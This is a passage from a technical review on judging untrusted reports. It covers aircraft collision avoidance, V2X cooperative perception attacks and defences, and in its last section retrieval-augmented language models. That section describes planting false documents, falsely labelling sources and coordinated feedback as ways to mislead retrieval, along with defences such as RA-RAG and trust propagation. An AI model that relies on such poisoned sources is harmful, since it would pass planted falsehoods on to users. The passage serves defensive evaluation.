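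Thompson's result suggests that the limit rarely rejects genuine broadcasts, but the evidence comes from only four aircraft with the same model of transponder. None of them sent deliberately false positions, so the flights do not show how many false positions the limit would reject.

### Checking less when there is more time

In the SESAR tests, TCAS repeated the comparison every 10 to 60 seconds, most often every 60. A newer mode, extended hybrid surveillance, does not interrogate distant aircraft, relying instead on the quality figures in the broadcast and the strength of the received signal. The table shows the distances that EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, used to simulate this system for approaching aircraft below 18,000 feet. The real system switches according to signal strength and the time left before a possible conflict.

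| Distance | Position used for tracking | Interrogations |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 nautical miles | Broadcast | None |
| 7 to 30 nautical miles | Broadcast, with repeated checks | Usually every 10 to 60 s |
| Up to 7 nautical miles | TCAS's own measurement | Every 1 to 5 s |

For an aircraft flying away, the checks stop only beyond 37 nautical miles. The gap between 30 and 37 keeps the system from switching back and forth near the boundary.

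If a false broadcast makes a harmless aircraft seem threatening, TCAS starts interrogating it, finds its true position and gives no alert, so the mistake does little harm. If the broadcast makes a threatening aircraft seem harmless, TCAS may fail to interrogate it in time. The signal-strength check is meant to prevent this. A received signal stronger than −68 dBm suggests that the sender is close, so TCAS resumes its checks whatever position the broadcast contains.

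The SESAR Joint Undertaking examined about 142,000 signal values from 502 aircraft during flight tests. Only 12 of them, from five aircraft, were too weak to trigger the check when the aircraft was already close enough in time to count as a possible threat. These weak readings were isolated, so they did not delay the switch to active measurement. But no aircraft broadcast a false position during the tests, so the check was never tested against the problem it was designed for. The tests also relied on older broadcast formats, because few aircraft in Europe used the version that the new mode requires.

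On the first flights, near Toulouse, the new mode reduced interrogations by an estimated 71% relative to a calculated baseline, which assumed that ordinary TCAS would have interrogated each distant aircraft every five seconds. On later flights, which were analysed in more detail, radio channel load fell by about 83%. In a simulation based on 1,279 aircraft over central Europe, replies to interrogations fell by up to 89% if every TCAS aircraft used the new mode and every aircraft with a suitable transponder broadcast its position.

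TCAS can rely on doubtful broadcasts at long range because it has time to replace them with its own measurements before it must act. The car at the junction cannot interrogate a vehicle that may not have a transponder, and it cannot measure anything behind the building, so it has to slow down to gain time for a measurement.

### What an uncrewed aircraft can verify

Small drones often have no room for a directional antenna. Sagetech Avionics' *Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance*, a project funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested whether a single omnidirectional antenna would be enough. Such an antenna can measure the range to another aircraft but not its bearing. The test aircraft carried a prototype of ACAS Xr, a collision avoidance system from the newer ACAS X family.

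One aim of the project was to sort the fields of a broadcast into those a receiver can verify, partly verify or not verify at all. The final report does not contain this list, but much of it follows from the measurement method.

| Field | Evidence from outside the broadcast | What can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Time taken by the reply | Errors within the limit |
| Altitude | Altitude in the transponder's reply | An altitude that is wrong in both messages |
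| Bearing | None | Any direction at the correct range |
| Speed and heading | Changes in the measured range | Sideways motion |

The system accepts a broadcast if its ground range is within 1,115 feet (340 m) of the measured range and its altitude is within 100 feet. If the check doesn't use bearing, an aircraft five nautical miles to the left could claim to be five nautical miles to the right and pass. The altitude check is also weak against a dishonest sender, because the same aircraft supplies both altitudes.

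Sagetech flew a TigerShark drone against a light aircraft in three rounds of tests. In some encounters in the last two rounds, it added false offsets to the light aircraft's broadcast position. In one encounter, the system accepted an error of 500 feet and rejected one of 1,750 feet, as intended. In others, it rejected broadcasts with no added error or accepted some outside the limits. Sagetech gives no overall rate for either mistake in its final report, so the results don't show how often the check fails.

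Some of the wrong acceptances may occur because the system treats a broadcast as valid if it passes either of two checks, one by the radio receiver and one by the tracking software. This rule prevents a single faulty check from rejecting a true broadcast, but it gives a false broadcast two chances to pass. If each check independently accepted 5% of false broadcasts, the pair would accept almost 10%. Sagetech Avionics often found that the system treated data as valid after the receiver's check had failed, and it recommended a review of the rule.

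The system also sometimes continued to track an aircraft from its broadcast after validation had failed. Detecting a bad report does little good if the receiver still acts on it. Sagetech accepts that the broadcast may be the best choice when nothing else is available, but recommends switching to the receiver's own measurements when it has them.

### When the second source repeats the first

A drone can also check the report against another source. In a companion project, Sagetech Avionics' *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS Xr DAA*, ground-based radar systems sent tracks to aircraft carrying ACAS Xr. One of them, Vantis, passed on the other aircraft's own broadcast whenever it received one, and used radar only when it did not. The broadcast and the Vantis feed could therefore agree only because they were copies of the same claim. The other system, DeTect, could not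 measure altitude, so the engineers filled it in from the matching broadcast.

They also repeated each DeTect measurement, because the radar produced one about every three seconds and ACAS Xr was designed for one every second. A tracker that treats the copies as independent will overestimate their accuracy, as it would with a relayed report.

Delay was a more visible problem. DeTect's data typically took more than three seconds to reach the tracker, while the Vantis data took about 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on average. Two aircraft closing at 100 m/s get 300 m closer in three seconds. Partly because of these delays, the tracker sometimes showed one aircraft as two or more. Radar coverage was also incomplete. Only six of 34 test runs with Vantis radar data met the standard's requirement to track the other aircraft at least 95% of the time. Sagetech Avionics still found the feeds useful when no broadcast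 was available, which is also when the feeds are most likely to provide independent evidence.

### Trust and uncertainty in a driving plan

A car's planner has to turn uncertain reports into steering and braking. *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (Redmill and Srinivasan, 2025) describes a system built for this purpose for the US Department of Transportation and tested in simulation. The system checks the sources, merges their object lists with inverse-variance weighting, and passes the resulting tracks and variances to the planner.

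The planner uses model predictive control. Every 0.05 seconds, it calculates the best steering and acceleration for the next two or three seconds and carries out only the first step. It must also keep the probability of a collision within a risk budget, which is 10% over the whole plan in the T-junction tests. The planner divides this budget among the objects whose predicted paths come within three car lengths of its own, and then among the time steps.

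Variance affects the plan through the clearance that the car leaves. For a distance along one line, the extra clearance is

extra clearance = z × typical error

where z depends on the permitted risk and is 2.33 for a risk of 1%. In the first version of the junction example, the car's own variance of 4 m² calls for 4.7 m of extra clearance, and the combined variance of 0.8 m² calls for only 2.1 m. If the stranger's true variance is 9 m² instead of the claimed 1 m², the combined estimate really needs 5.7 m. A false claim of accuracy therefore makes the car pass too close, even if the source reports a real vehicle.

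If the planner cannot find a path that meets all its limits, the car slows down along its current path until the planner finds one, and stops if necessary. The last column of the table shows how often the planner found a valid path in the three scenarios without an attacker. Deviation is the sideways distance from the original route.

| Scenario | Average deviation | Largest deviation | Steps with a valid path |
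|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn using the car's own sensors, oncoming vehicle behaves normally | 0.66 m | 3.28 m | 98.4% |
| Same turn, oncoming vehicle swerves towards the car | 0.74 m | 3.69 m | 98.3% |
| Left turn, two connected vehicles report a hidden moving vehicle | 0.39 m | 1.32 m | 100% |
| Right turn, one connected vehicle reports a hidden stationary vehicle | 0.58–0.69 m | 2.82–2.87 m | 100% |

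The car avoided a collision in every case, but Redmill and Srinivasan limited its swerves to 0.6 m because larger ones more often left the planner without a valid path. They give no results for the last two turns without the shared data, so the experiments show that the planner can use such reports but not how much safer the reports make the turns.

The fourth scenario added an attacker to the right turn. The attacker reported a phantom vehicle just ahead of the real stationary one, which would have forced the car to take further action. The system compared the attacker's object list with the ground that other vehicles reported as empty. Each source started with a trust score of 0.7, and the system permanently excluded any source whose score fell below 0.5. The attacker's score rose at first because no other connected vehicle was in range to contradict it. The score fell once another vehicle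 arrived, and the system excluded the attacker before the car reached the junction, so the car made the turn without reacting to the phantom.

This result depended on a second witness arriving in time. It is also little evidence of how the planner handles doubt, because the phantom was gone before it could affect the turn. Redmill and Srinivasan use trust only to decide whether to exclude a source, so a source scoring 0.51 has as much influence as one scoring 0.9, while one scoring 0.49 has none. An honest vehicle that falls below the cutoff because of detection errors is also permanently excluded, and their separate test of the trust scores produced some false alarms at a busy junction.

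The risk budget covers uncertainty about where an object is, but not about whether it exists. If the stranger alone could see the side road, its trust score would rise from 0.7 towards the maximum of 0.9, and the planner would treat the reported vehicle as certainly real. To use the 13% estimate instead, the planner would need to store the probability that each tracked object exists and include it when comparing the consequences of slowing down, looking again and stopping.

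## Testing whether the weighting works

Redmill and Srinivasan tested their planner against a single attacker, which another vehicle exposed before the car reached the junction. Anyone approving a system for public roads needs harder tests, because a method that catches one kind of false report can miss another.

### Conditions a test should include

| Condition | How to create it | What to look for |
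|---|---|---|
| Honest but poor sources | Add clock errors, misaligned sensors and missed objects, with no attack | The source loses weight but stays in use |
| One false object among many true ones | Put one phantom in a list with 19 real vehicles | Trust falls although 95% of the reports are right |
| Slow drift | Move a real object by less than the gate allows in each frame | How far the track moves before detection |
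| Short and long attacks | Vary the length from a few frames to several seconds | A separate detection rate for each length |
| Colluding sources | Add attackers until they make up half the sources with a view | Growing doubt rather than a confident wrong answer |
| Attackers who know the defence | Fix the thresholds, then let the attacker adapt | The worst result as well as the average |

A test should also include faulty and dishonest sources together. In one simulated setting, Asavisanu and colleagues gave 2.5% of vehicles a bad sensor and made another 2.5% attackers. The vehicles with bad sensors misjudged their surroundings, so they also voted against all the others. Some attackers switched between sending good and bad data to avoid detection.

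The tester also needs a comparison without an attack. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated the same hour of traffic eleven times, with the same 1,870 vehicles, routes and random seeds. One run had no attacks, nine had one group of attacks each, and one combined all nine groups. As another control, *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) keeps only routes that the car drives without a violation when its perception is perfect, so any violation in the real test must come from the shared perception.

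### What to measure

The basic measures are the detection rate, which is the share of attackers that a defence flags, and the false-positive rate. Studies count these in different units, and *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) counts transmissions instead of sources. If an honest vehicle sends ten messages a second, a false-positive rate of 1.5% per message produces nine false alarms a minute. If the defence makes one judgement per encounter, the same rate means that it wrongly flags about one honest vehicle in 67.

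Both rates depend on the threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the ranking score given earlier for SABER and MATE. This area does not show how a method performs at the chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues measured similar areas for MATE (0.78) and SABER (0.82) against one removal attack on feature maps, but at the thresholds used, MATE flagged 26% of honest vehicles and SABER flagged 1.3%.

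Detection rates also miss much of the effect of weighting, because a lower weight can reduce errors without any flag. The tester should therefore compare the error of the combined estimate with the error from the car's own sensors alone. The tester should also check the stated uncertainty by dividing squared errors by the calculated variance, which should give an average of about 1. At the junction, a stranger with a true variance of 9 m² would raise that average to 5.9/0.8, or about 7. Similarly, about 13% of the objects that the system gives a 13% chance of existing should exist.

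A perception error matters most when it changes how the car drives. Gaber and colleagues record collisions and three measures of near misses:

- time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their present motion
- the braking needed to avoid a crash
- the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it

The simulated vehicles act on the messages they receive, and their new movements feed into later messages. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then accurately broadcast its changed movement, which affected another vehicle. A trust score for the vehicle that reacted would not reveal the problem, because its own message was accurate.

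Their 76 kinds of attack cover hazard warnings and the messages vehicles send about themselves, but not false entries in an object list. Their simulations also turned off message security, and turned off the simulator's safe-speed check for vehicles acting on messages. The collision counts are therefore useful for comparing attacks but not for estimating the risk on a real road.

### Why most flags can be wrong

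Suppose a detector flags 90% of malicious sources and 1.5% of honest ones, and one source in 1,000 is malicious. The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, but the detector's rates are close to SABER's for removal attacks. This example uses SABER's false-positive rate from before the attack began, rather than the 3.5% at the end, because with so few attackers almost every honest vehicle is in an area without one.

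Among 100,000 sources, the detector flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and about 1,500 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 6% of its flags are correct. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.015 = 60, which is strong evidence, but the starting odds of 1 to 999 are so low that a flagged source is still probably honest.

| Share of sources that are malicious | Share of flags that are correct |
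|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 38% |
| 1 in 5 | 94% |

The bottom row matches Gaber and colleagues' simulation, in which 20% of the vehicles were attackers. Liu and colleagues' cases had one attacker among three to five vehicles. A detector can perform very well in such tests and still be wrong about most of the sources it flags on the road.

If one source in 1,000 is malicious, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 independent honest sources with no false flags. Liu and colleagues' 688 cases contain at most 2,752 honest vehicles, and many of those are repeats because the cases' time windows overlap.

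A second, independent flag would raise the chance that the source is malicious from 6% to 78%. But an honest vehicle with a misaligned lidar will probably fail the same test twice, so the second flag should come from a different kind of check.

### Lower weight or exclusion

A flagged source in this example is about as likely to be malicious as the stranger at the junction, to whom the car assigned a 5% probability of lying. The car's calculation still favored slowing down in response to the stranger's report.

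With the same error rates and a starting probability of 1%, a report of a hidden vehicle raises the probability that the vehicle exists to 47% if the source is unflagged and 11% if it is flagged. Under the losses assumed earlier, the car would stop in the first case and slow down to look in the second. If it excluded the flagged source, the probability would stay at 1% and the car would only ease off, even though the source is honest in 94% of cases.

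Permanent exclusion also lets mistakes accumulate. If each encounter has an independent 1.5% chance of a false flag, 78% of honest vehicles will have at least one after 100 encounters. Lowering a vehicle's weight and restoring it after good reports avoids this. A single flag can justify lowering the weight at once and asking an authority to investigate, but revoking a certificate needs stronger evidence.

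In *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026) measured how much harm an overcautious defence can do. They used V2X-Sim, a simulated data set in which several vehicles and a roadside unit share feature maps.

| Configuration | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All sources, no attack | 94.8 |
| One corrupted source, no defence | 94.1 |
| Corrupted source removed | 93.9 |
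| Car's own sensors only | 88.4 |
| Trust scores based on the roadside unit | 81.5 |
| Trust scores based on the car | 73.7 |

The two trust-based defences reduced accuracy by 13 and 21 points, far more than the 0.7 points lost to the corrupted source. Zhao, Tang and Zhang explain that the defences mostly suppressed useful data from honest sources. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ignoring every other source would have reduced accuracy by only 6.4 points. The defences probably also changed the feature maps in ways that the fusion network had not learned to handle. The corruption was random noise rather than a designed attack, so the 0.7-point loss is a poor estimate of the damage a skilled attacker could do.

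Honest sources matter more on real roads, where there are fewer of them. In DAIR-V2X, a data set of real recordings, adding one roadside unit raised average precision by 7.1 points. In one part of V2X-Real, another real-world data set, the car had no partner within 70 m in 27% of frames. A car with only one partner loses all the benefit of cooperation if it wrongly excludes that partner.

### Small shifts that change a car's path

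*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) studies a form of slow drift in which an insider that shares feature maps makes a real, visible vehicle appear out of place by at most 0.5 m in any frame. This can make the victim brake unnecessarily if the vehicle is shifted towards its lane, or too late if a stopped vehicle is shifted out of the lane.

The attack was tested on simulated recordings from OPV2V and real ones from V2X-Real. Larger shifts of 0.5 to 2 m were tried in 300 simulated and 200 real single-frame cases. The detected box overlapped the intended false position by more than half in 75% to 94% of the simulated cases, depending on the fusion network, and in 76% of the real ones.

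The multi-frame tests used 102 simulated and 45 real cases, with an attack lasting three frames. The tracker turned the attack's small displacements into about 1.4 m of error, and the software that predicts other vehicles' paths extended the false movement further. On OPV2V, the predicted path was on average 9.7 to 9.8 m from the true one when the attacker fully knew the prediction software, and 2.4 to 2.7 m when the attacker could only query it.

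The average deviation of almost 10 m may reflect a few extreme cases, or the deviation the attacker was aiming for. Zhang, Zhang and Mao also report that the fully informed attacker intended a median deviation of about 9 m but achieved about 3 m.

A case counts as dangerous if the predicted path comes within 3 m of the victim, a distance expected to trigger emergency braking. On the OPV2V dataset, 19% to 50% of cases met this criterion. The two vehicles were already close in the cases selected for the test, and the attack reduced the average nearest distance by less than a metre.

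### Results when the victim can react

Recorded data cannot show whether the victim would brake, so Zhang, Zhang and Mao also ran the attack in the CARLA simulator with a complete driving system. In 9 of 12 runs, the victim braked on a clear road. It lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. In the worst case, it slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h.

In 4 of 10 other runs, the victim braked late for a stopped vehicle that partly blocked its lane. The time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5, and some runs ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h.

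With so few runs, the true rates could plausibly be from 43% to 95% for false braking and from 12% to 74% for late braking. The only other cooperating vehicle was the attacker, so no honest source could contradict it. The experiment shows that small errors can pass through a whole driving system, but not how often they would do so in traffic with honest sources.

### Why existing defences miss small shifts

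Zhang, Zhang and Mao set each defence to a 5% false-positive rate. Random guessing at that rate would detect 5% of attacks. Against the multi-frame attacks, CAD detected 5% to 13%, LUCIA 4% to 9% and MADE 6% to 8%. ROBOSAC and MATE detected at most 5% of the single-frame attacks.

Methods that compare boxes miss these shifts because the true and false boxes still overlap. If a car 4 m long and 2 m wide is shifted sideways by 0.5 m, the two boxes share 6 m² of a combined 10 m², an overlap of 0.6. Liu and colleagues' tests of MATE, SABER and ROBOSAC treated two boxes as the same object at an overlap of 0.3. CAD checks for occupied ground that another vehicle marks as free, but the shift puts only 2 m² of the car on new ground, which is below the threshold of about 2.7 m² in an example from the May study.

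LUCIA compares whole feature maps. A map in these tests had about 140,000 cells, and the attack changed about 50 of them, less than 0.04%. The attacker's trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

Tighter thresholds would catch more of these shifts but would also flag honest vehicles. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes position errors of about a metre in ordinary satellite navigation that change over time. The objects an honest sender reports can therefore drift further than the attack moves them.

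### Checking one object at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Mao's own defence, PoseGuard, examines small parts of the feature map in three steps:

1. It selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the car's planned path.
2. It keeps those for which the merged detection differs from the car's own.
3. It cuts out the part of each sender's feature map around the object and measures how far these parts differ.

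Fifty changed cells stand out much more in a cut-out of a few hundred cells than in the whole map. PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the multi-frame attacks on OPV2V at a false-positive rate of 5%, and flagged the attack in all 22 CARLA runs. It runs in less than 5 ms.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao compared only the third step with other defences and assumed the affected object had already been selected. A working system would also depend on the first two steps. A false-positive rate of 5% is high for a check that runs continuously. If a car checked three objects ten times a second, it would get 1.5 false alarms a second unless the second step removed them. An object that only other vehicles can see would presumably always pass the second step, so that step would remove few false alarms at the hidden side road. PoseGuard also flags an object without determining how the car should respond.

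An attacker who knows the defence is a more serious problem. PoseGuard mainly detects the unusually strong features that the attack uses to outweigh honest senders, so an attacker can usually evade it by not strengthening its features. In the single-frame tests on V2X-Real, removing this strengthening reduced the attack's success rate from 76% to 58% and detection from 80.5% to 9%.

Single-frame attacks succeeded more often when the attacker and the victim used different perception networks, linked by a layer that translates their features (87.5%), than when they used the same network (73.3%). A second attacker strengthened the attack, but a third added little.

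### Simulated and real recordings

The May study used the same fusion network on OPV2V and V2X-Real, so its results on the two datasets can be compared directly. The ranges cover attackers with different knowledge of the prediction software.

| Multi-frame test | OPV2V (simulated) | V2X-Real (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error without an attack | 0.7 m | 3.1 m |
| Average deviation, fully informed attacker | 9.7 m | 5.7 m |
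| Dangerous cases | 19–50% | 7–11% |
| Best existing defence | 11–13% | 6–7% |
| PoseGuard | 80–84% | 49–53% |

Both the attack and the defences did worse on real data than in simulation. Ordinary prediction errors were more than four times as large on real data, which makes a small false shift harder to exploit and to detect. The 58% to 84% quoted for PoseGuard applies only to simulation, and on real recordings it missed about half the attacks. The real-data figures also rest on few cases, since 7% to 11% of 45 is only three to five.

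Real-world data sets contain few sources. *V2X-Real* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contains recordings from two vehicles and two roadside units, mostly at one junction and the streets around it. *V2V4Real* (2023) has two vehicles. *CooperScene* (2026) has three vehicles and a roadside unit, and also includes measured radio delays and packet losses. It is easier to add sources in simulation.

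| Data set | Origin | Sources sharing data | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | Simulated | 2.9 vehicles on average | 11,000 lidar frames |
| *SimBEV2X* | Simulated | Up to 8 vehicles and 4 roadside units | 258 scenes |
| *V2V4Real* | Real | 2 vehicles | 20,000 lidar frames |
| *V2X-Real* | Real | 2 vehicles and 2 roadside units | 33,000 lidar frames |

A tester needs more than two vehicles to study voting or collusion, but a simulation with many vehicles may include more witnesses than a real road has. In *Multi-V2X*, Li and Pei (2024) criticise earlier data sets for neglecting the share of vehicles that can communicate, and present a simulated data set in which that share varies.

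Zhao, Tang and Zhang cite an average of about 6% connected vehicles on a large real corridor, and therefore treat security results from dense, clean simulations as upper bounds. If ten other vehicles are near a junction and each has a 6% chance of being connected, at least one is connected 46% of the time. At least three, enough for one attacker and two honest witnesses, are connected only 2% of the time. SABER's spoofing tests always had two honest witnesses.

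The audit also shows how the choice of test frames can mislead a road authority. In one part of V2X-Real, a roadside unit seemed to help about 17 times as much when no other connected vehicle was nearby, but those frames also contained more distant objects. In a broader set of scenes, the ratio for the same model was 3.3.

### What field data can add

The largest recent field recordings contain standard messages rather than shared lidar data. *CAMASA* (Iandolo, Savarese and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 40 million Cooperative Awareness Messages and 2 million hazard warnings, collected in the Italian city of Modena from production cars, mainly Volkswagens. An earlier field data set, V2AIX, has over 285,000 messages from more than 2,380 vehicles and roadside units.

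Iandolo and colleagues also linked the parts of a journey that a car had reported under different identifiers. A roadside operator might use the same technique to keep a car's trust record when its identifier changes.

These recordings can help testers set realistic speeds, message intervals and gaps in radio coverage. They do not show how often deployed sources are wrong, because checking a car's stated position requires a second, more accurate measurement. The Modena messages also contain no lists of detected objects.

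Test data on fleets from several manufacturers is also lacking. Volkswagens dominate the Modena data, and V2X-Real used the same model of lidar on both vehicles. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes one real data set that combines different sensors, Mixed Signals, but that data set covers a single location for a short time. Many tests of misbehaviour detection still use simulated messages. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses VeReMi, the simulated data set that So, Sharma and Petit used to test their classifiers in 2018.

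These data sets do not show how common real attacks are, because the experimenters choose how many attackers to add. A carmaker could still estimate a detector's false-positive rate by running it on production cars without letting it change any weights. If one source in 1,000 is malicious, the detector in the earlier example would flag 1.6% of all sources, which is close to its false-positive rate of 1.5%. The carmaker would need to stage attacks to measure how many attackers the detector catches.

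## Applying these methods to language models that read outside sources

A language model that answers from outside documents has much the same problem as the car at the junction. It receives claims from sources it cannot inspect and must determine how much each claim should change its answer.

Language models usually read outside sources through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for the few that best match the question, often five or ten, and adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from that text and what it learned in training. A standard retriever ranks documents only by how well they match the question, so a false page on the right subject can rank as high as a true one. Tool outputs, such as search results, and messages from other AI agents also reach the model as text.

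Most steps at the junction have a counterpart.

| Step | Car at the junction | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Check the report | Signature, physical limits, gate | Web address, date, whether the text supports the claim |
| Combine reports | Average weighted by variance | Vote weighted by reliability |
| Allow for copies | Covariance intersection | One report per group of copies |
| Compare with own evidence | Camera, radar, lidar | Knowledge from training |
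| Estimate trust | Agreement with other sources | Agreement with other sources, user feedback |
| Settle contradictions | Third viewpoint, map of free ground | Comparison of individual claims |

### Reliability from cross-checking

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate how reliable each source is by comparing its answers with those of other sources. A source can be a website, a social media account or a single politician. Their system, RA-RAG, works much like MATE's alternating updates:

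1. It gives every source a weight of 1.
2. It puts a set of factual questions to each source separately. A language model reads only that source's documents and answers, or writes "I don't know" if they contain no answer.
3. For each question, it groups answers that mean the same thing and adds up the weights in each group. The group with the highest total becomes the provisional answer.
4. It sets each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the provisional ones, ignoring every "I don't know".
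5. It recalculates the weights and repeats steps 3 to 5 until they settle.

The weight in step 5 is

weight = number of sources × reliability − 1

Ignoring "I don't know" avoids penalising a source for something it doesn't cover, as does accounting for the field of view at the junction.

In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Three of six sources had no answer. Two gave November 2018, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and one gave November 2017, with 0.89. A majority vote would choose 2018. With six sources, the formula gives 2018 a total weight of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and 2017 a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG correctly chooses 2017.

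Summing weights can still undervalue a very reliable source. With six sources, two with a reliability of 0.6 have a combined weight of 5.2, so they outvote one with a reliability of 0.95, whose weight is 4.7. If there are six possible answers and the sources err independently, with each wrong answer equally likely, Bayes' rule favours the single source's answer by about 1.7 to 1.

Most of the tests used simulated sources. Hwang and colleagues took questions from three public data sets, generated true and false documents, and gave each source a 60% chance of covering a question. They used 200 questions per data set to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. RA-RAG beat the other practical methods, and its advantage grew with the number of sources. In one test, each of nine sources was either 90% or 10% reliable. Simple majority voting performed much worse once more than four sources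 were unreliable, while RA-RAG's performance declined less.

The limit of one half described earlier still applies despite that result. RA-RAG starts with equal weights, so if five of nine sources always gave the same false answer, it would rate those five as reliable. It can handle an unreliable majority only if the false answers differ or some of the unreliable sources have no answer.

Querying every source takes a lot of computation, so RA-RAG can stop after the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model processed by 99.1% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. When the four most reliable sources were used without checking relevance, accuracy was 68.9%.

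Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and one account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The last column shows how often a system would be right if it always gave a source's claims their more common verdict.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Reliability from fact checks | Claims judged correctly | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
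| Politician A | 388 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 95% | 84% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 93% | 61% |
| Account on X | 244 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 80% | 74% |

The reliability estimates are close, but on the X account's claims the method did only six points better than calling every one true. The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and a news search may return articles that repeat PolitiFact's verdicts, so the comparison may not be fully independent. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to struggle on specialised topics with few other sources. They also warn that a reliable account could suddenly spread falsehoods if hacked. With a single score per source, many accurate articles can also hide a false one.

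### Ranking documents by trust

An approach that takes less computation is to change the ranking so that the model reads better documents. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed value for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. A peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.5 then scores 0.475 and ranks above an AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.27.

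A test of this method used ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which contained planted false claims. The share of top-five results that were on the right topic, whether true or not, rose from 48% to 72%. The share that were planted documents fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places across the ten questions, and it rose for two questions.

The planted documents were also accurately labeled as AI-generated or user-written. If publishers choose their own labels, a label is no more reliable than a variance claimed by the sender. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that planted documents were harder to suppress when their labels falsely claimed a more trusted source, and they acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the penalty entirely this way.

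Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, estimate trust for each document instead. They link documents that come from the same source, support each other or contradict each other, then choose the trust values τ that make this total as small as possible:

- for each supporting or same-source pair, w(τᵢ − τⱼ)²
- for each contradictory pair, w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)²
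- for each document with user feedback, (τᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here w is the confidence in the link, and y is close to 1 for a document that users marked as reliable and close to 0 for one they marked as unreliable.

The feedback is essential because the links between documents cannot show on their own which side is right. Suppose document A contradicts B and C, which support each other. Trust values of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B and C give a total of zero, but so do 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B and C. The car had the same problem with two sources at 46 m and two at 50 m. Here, feedback on A is enough to determine all three values.

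Li and Chen tested the method on 300 questions from each of three data sets, with about 800 to 1,000 documents per set. Half the questions had synthetic documents that contradicted the correct answer. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on two of the data sets when 30% of documents had feedback.

| Version | Factual documents in the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No trust estimates | 51% | 31% |
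| Feedback used only on the documents that received it | 62% | 36% |
| Feedback spread through support and contradiction | 79% | 44% |
| Feedback also spread through shared sources | 92% | 49% |

The increase from 79% to 92% may not carry over to real documents. These two data sets do not identify sources, so Li and Chen made up source groups and never put factual and contradictory documents in the same group. Feedback on one document therefore revealed whether its whole group was factual or contradictory. On the web, one site can publish both true and false pages.

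The feedback was also simulated. Even when 40% of the labels were wrong, the method worked better than using no feedback. However, organised users would all promote the same false page, which is harder to correct than scattered mistakes.

### Choosing between conflicting documents

Better ranking still leaves contradictions among the documents the model reads. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, DCCD, that deals with them while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible token. DCCD calculates these scores from all the documents together and from each document alone.

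It then rates each document by adding two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how strongly the model answers "yes" when asked whether the document contains enough information to answer the question. The other measures how clearly the document favours one next token. The final score for each token is

score from all documents + m × (score from the top-rated document − score from the bottom-rated document)

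where m is the difference between those two documents' ratings. Suppose the tokens "8" and "12" score 2.0 and 2.3 with all the documents. The top-rated document gives them 4 and 1, the bottom-rated one gives them 1 and 3, and m is 1. The final scores are 5.0 and 0.3, so the model writes "8" instead of "12".

The hardest test was DRQA, a set of 568 invented company facts. For each question, the model received one correct document along with others that contained a false figure, an outdated figure or nothing useful. DCCD raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 17.8% to 21.5% with five documents and from 10.6% to 13.0% with ten.

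This is probably because both ratings measure how clearly a document answers the question, not whether the answer is true. A page that plainly states a false figure can therefore get a high rating, much as a sender can claim a high existence score for a phantom vehicle. DRQA's false documents even included slight signs of uncertainty, which a deliberate liar could leave out.

Other systems settle contradictions before the model starts writing. This matters most for long answers, where an early mistake can affect everything after it. *ArbGraph*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026), breaks the documents into single claims and merges those with the same meaning, so that repetition doesn't count as support. It then links the remaining claims that support or contradict one another. In each round, it takes the three contradictions in which both claims are most credible and most evenly matched, and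 asks a language model to choose between the claims if there is enough evidence.

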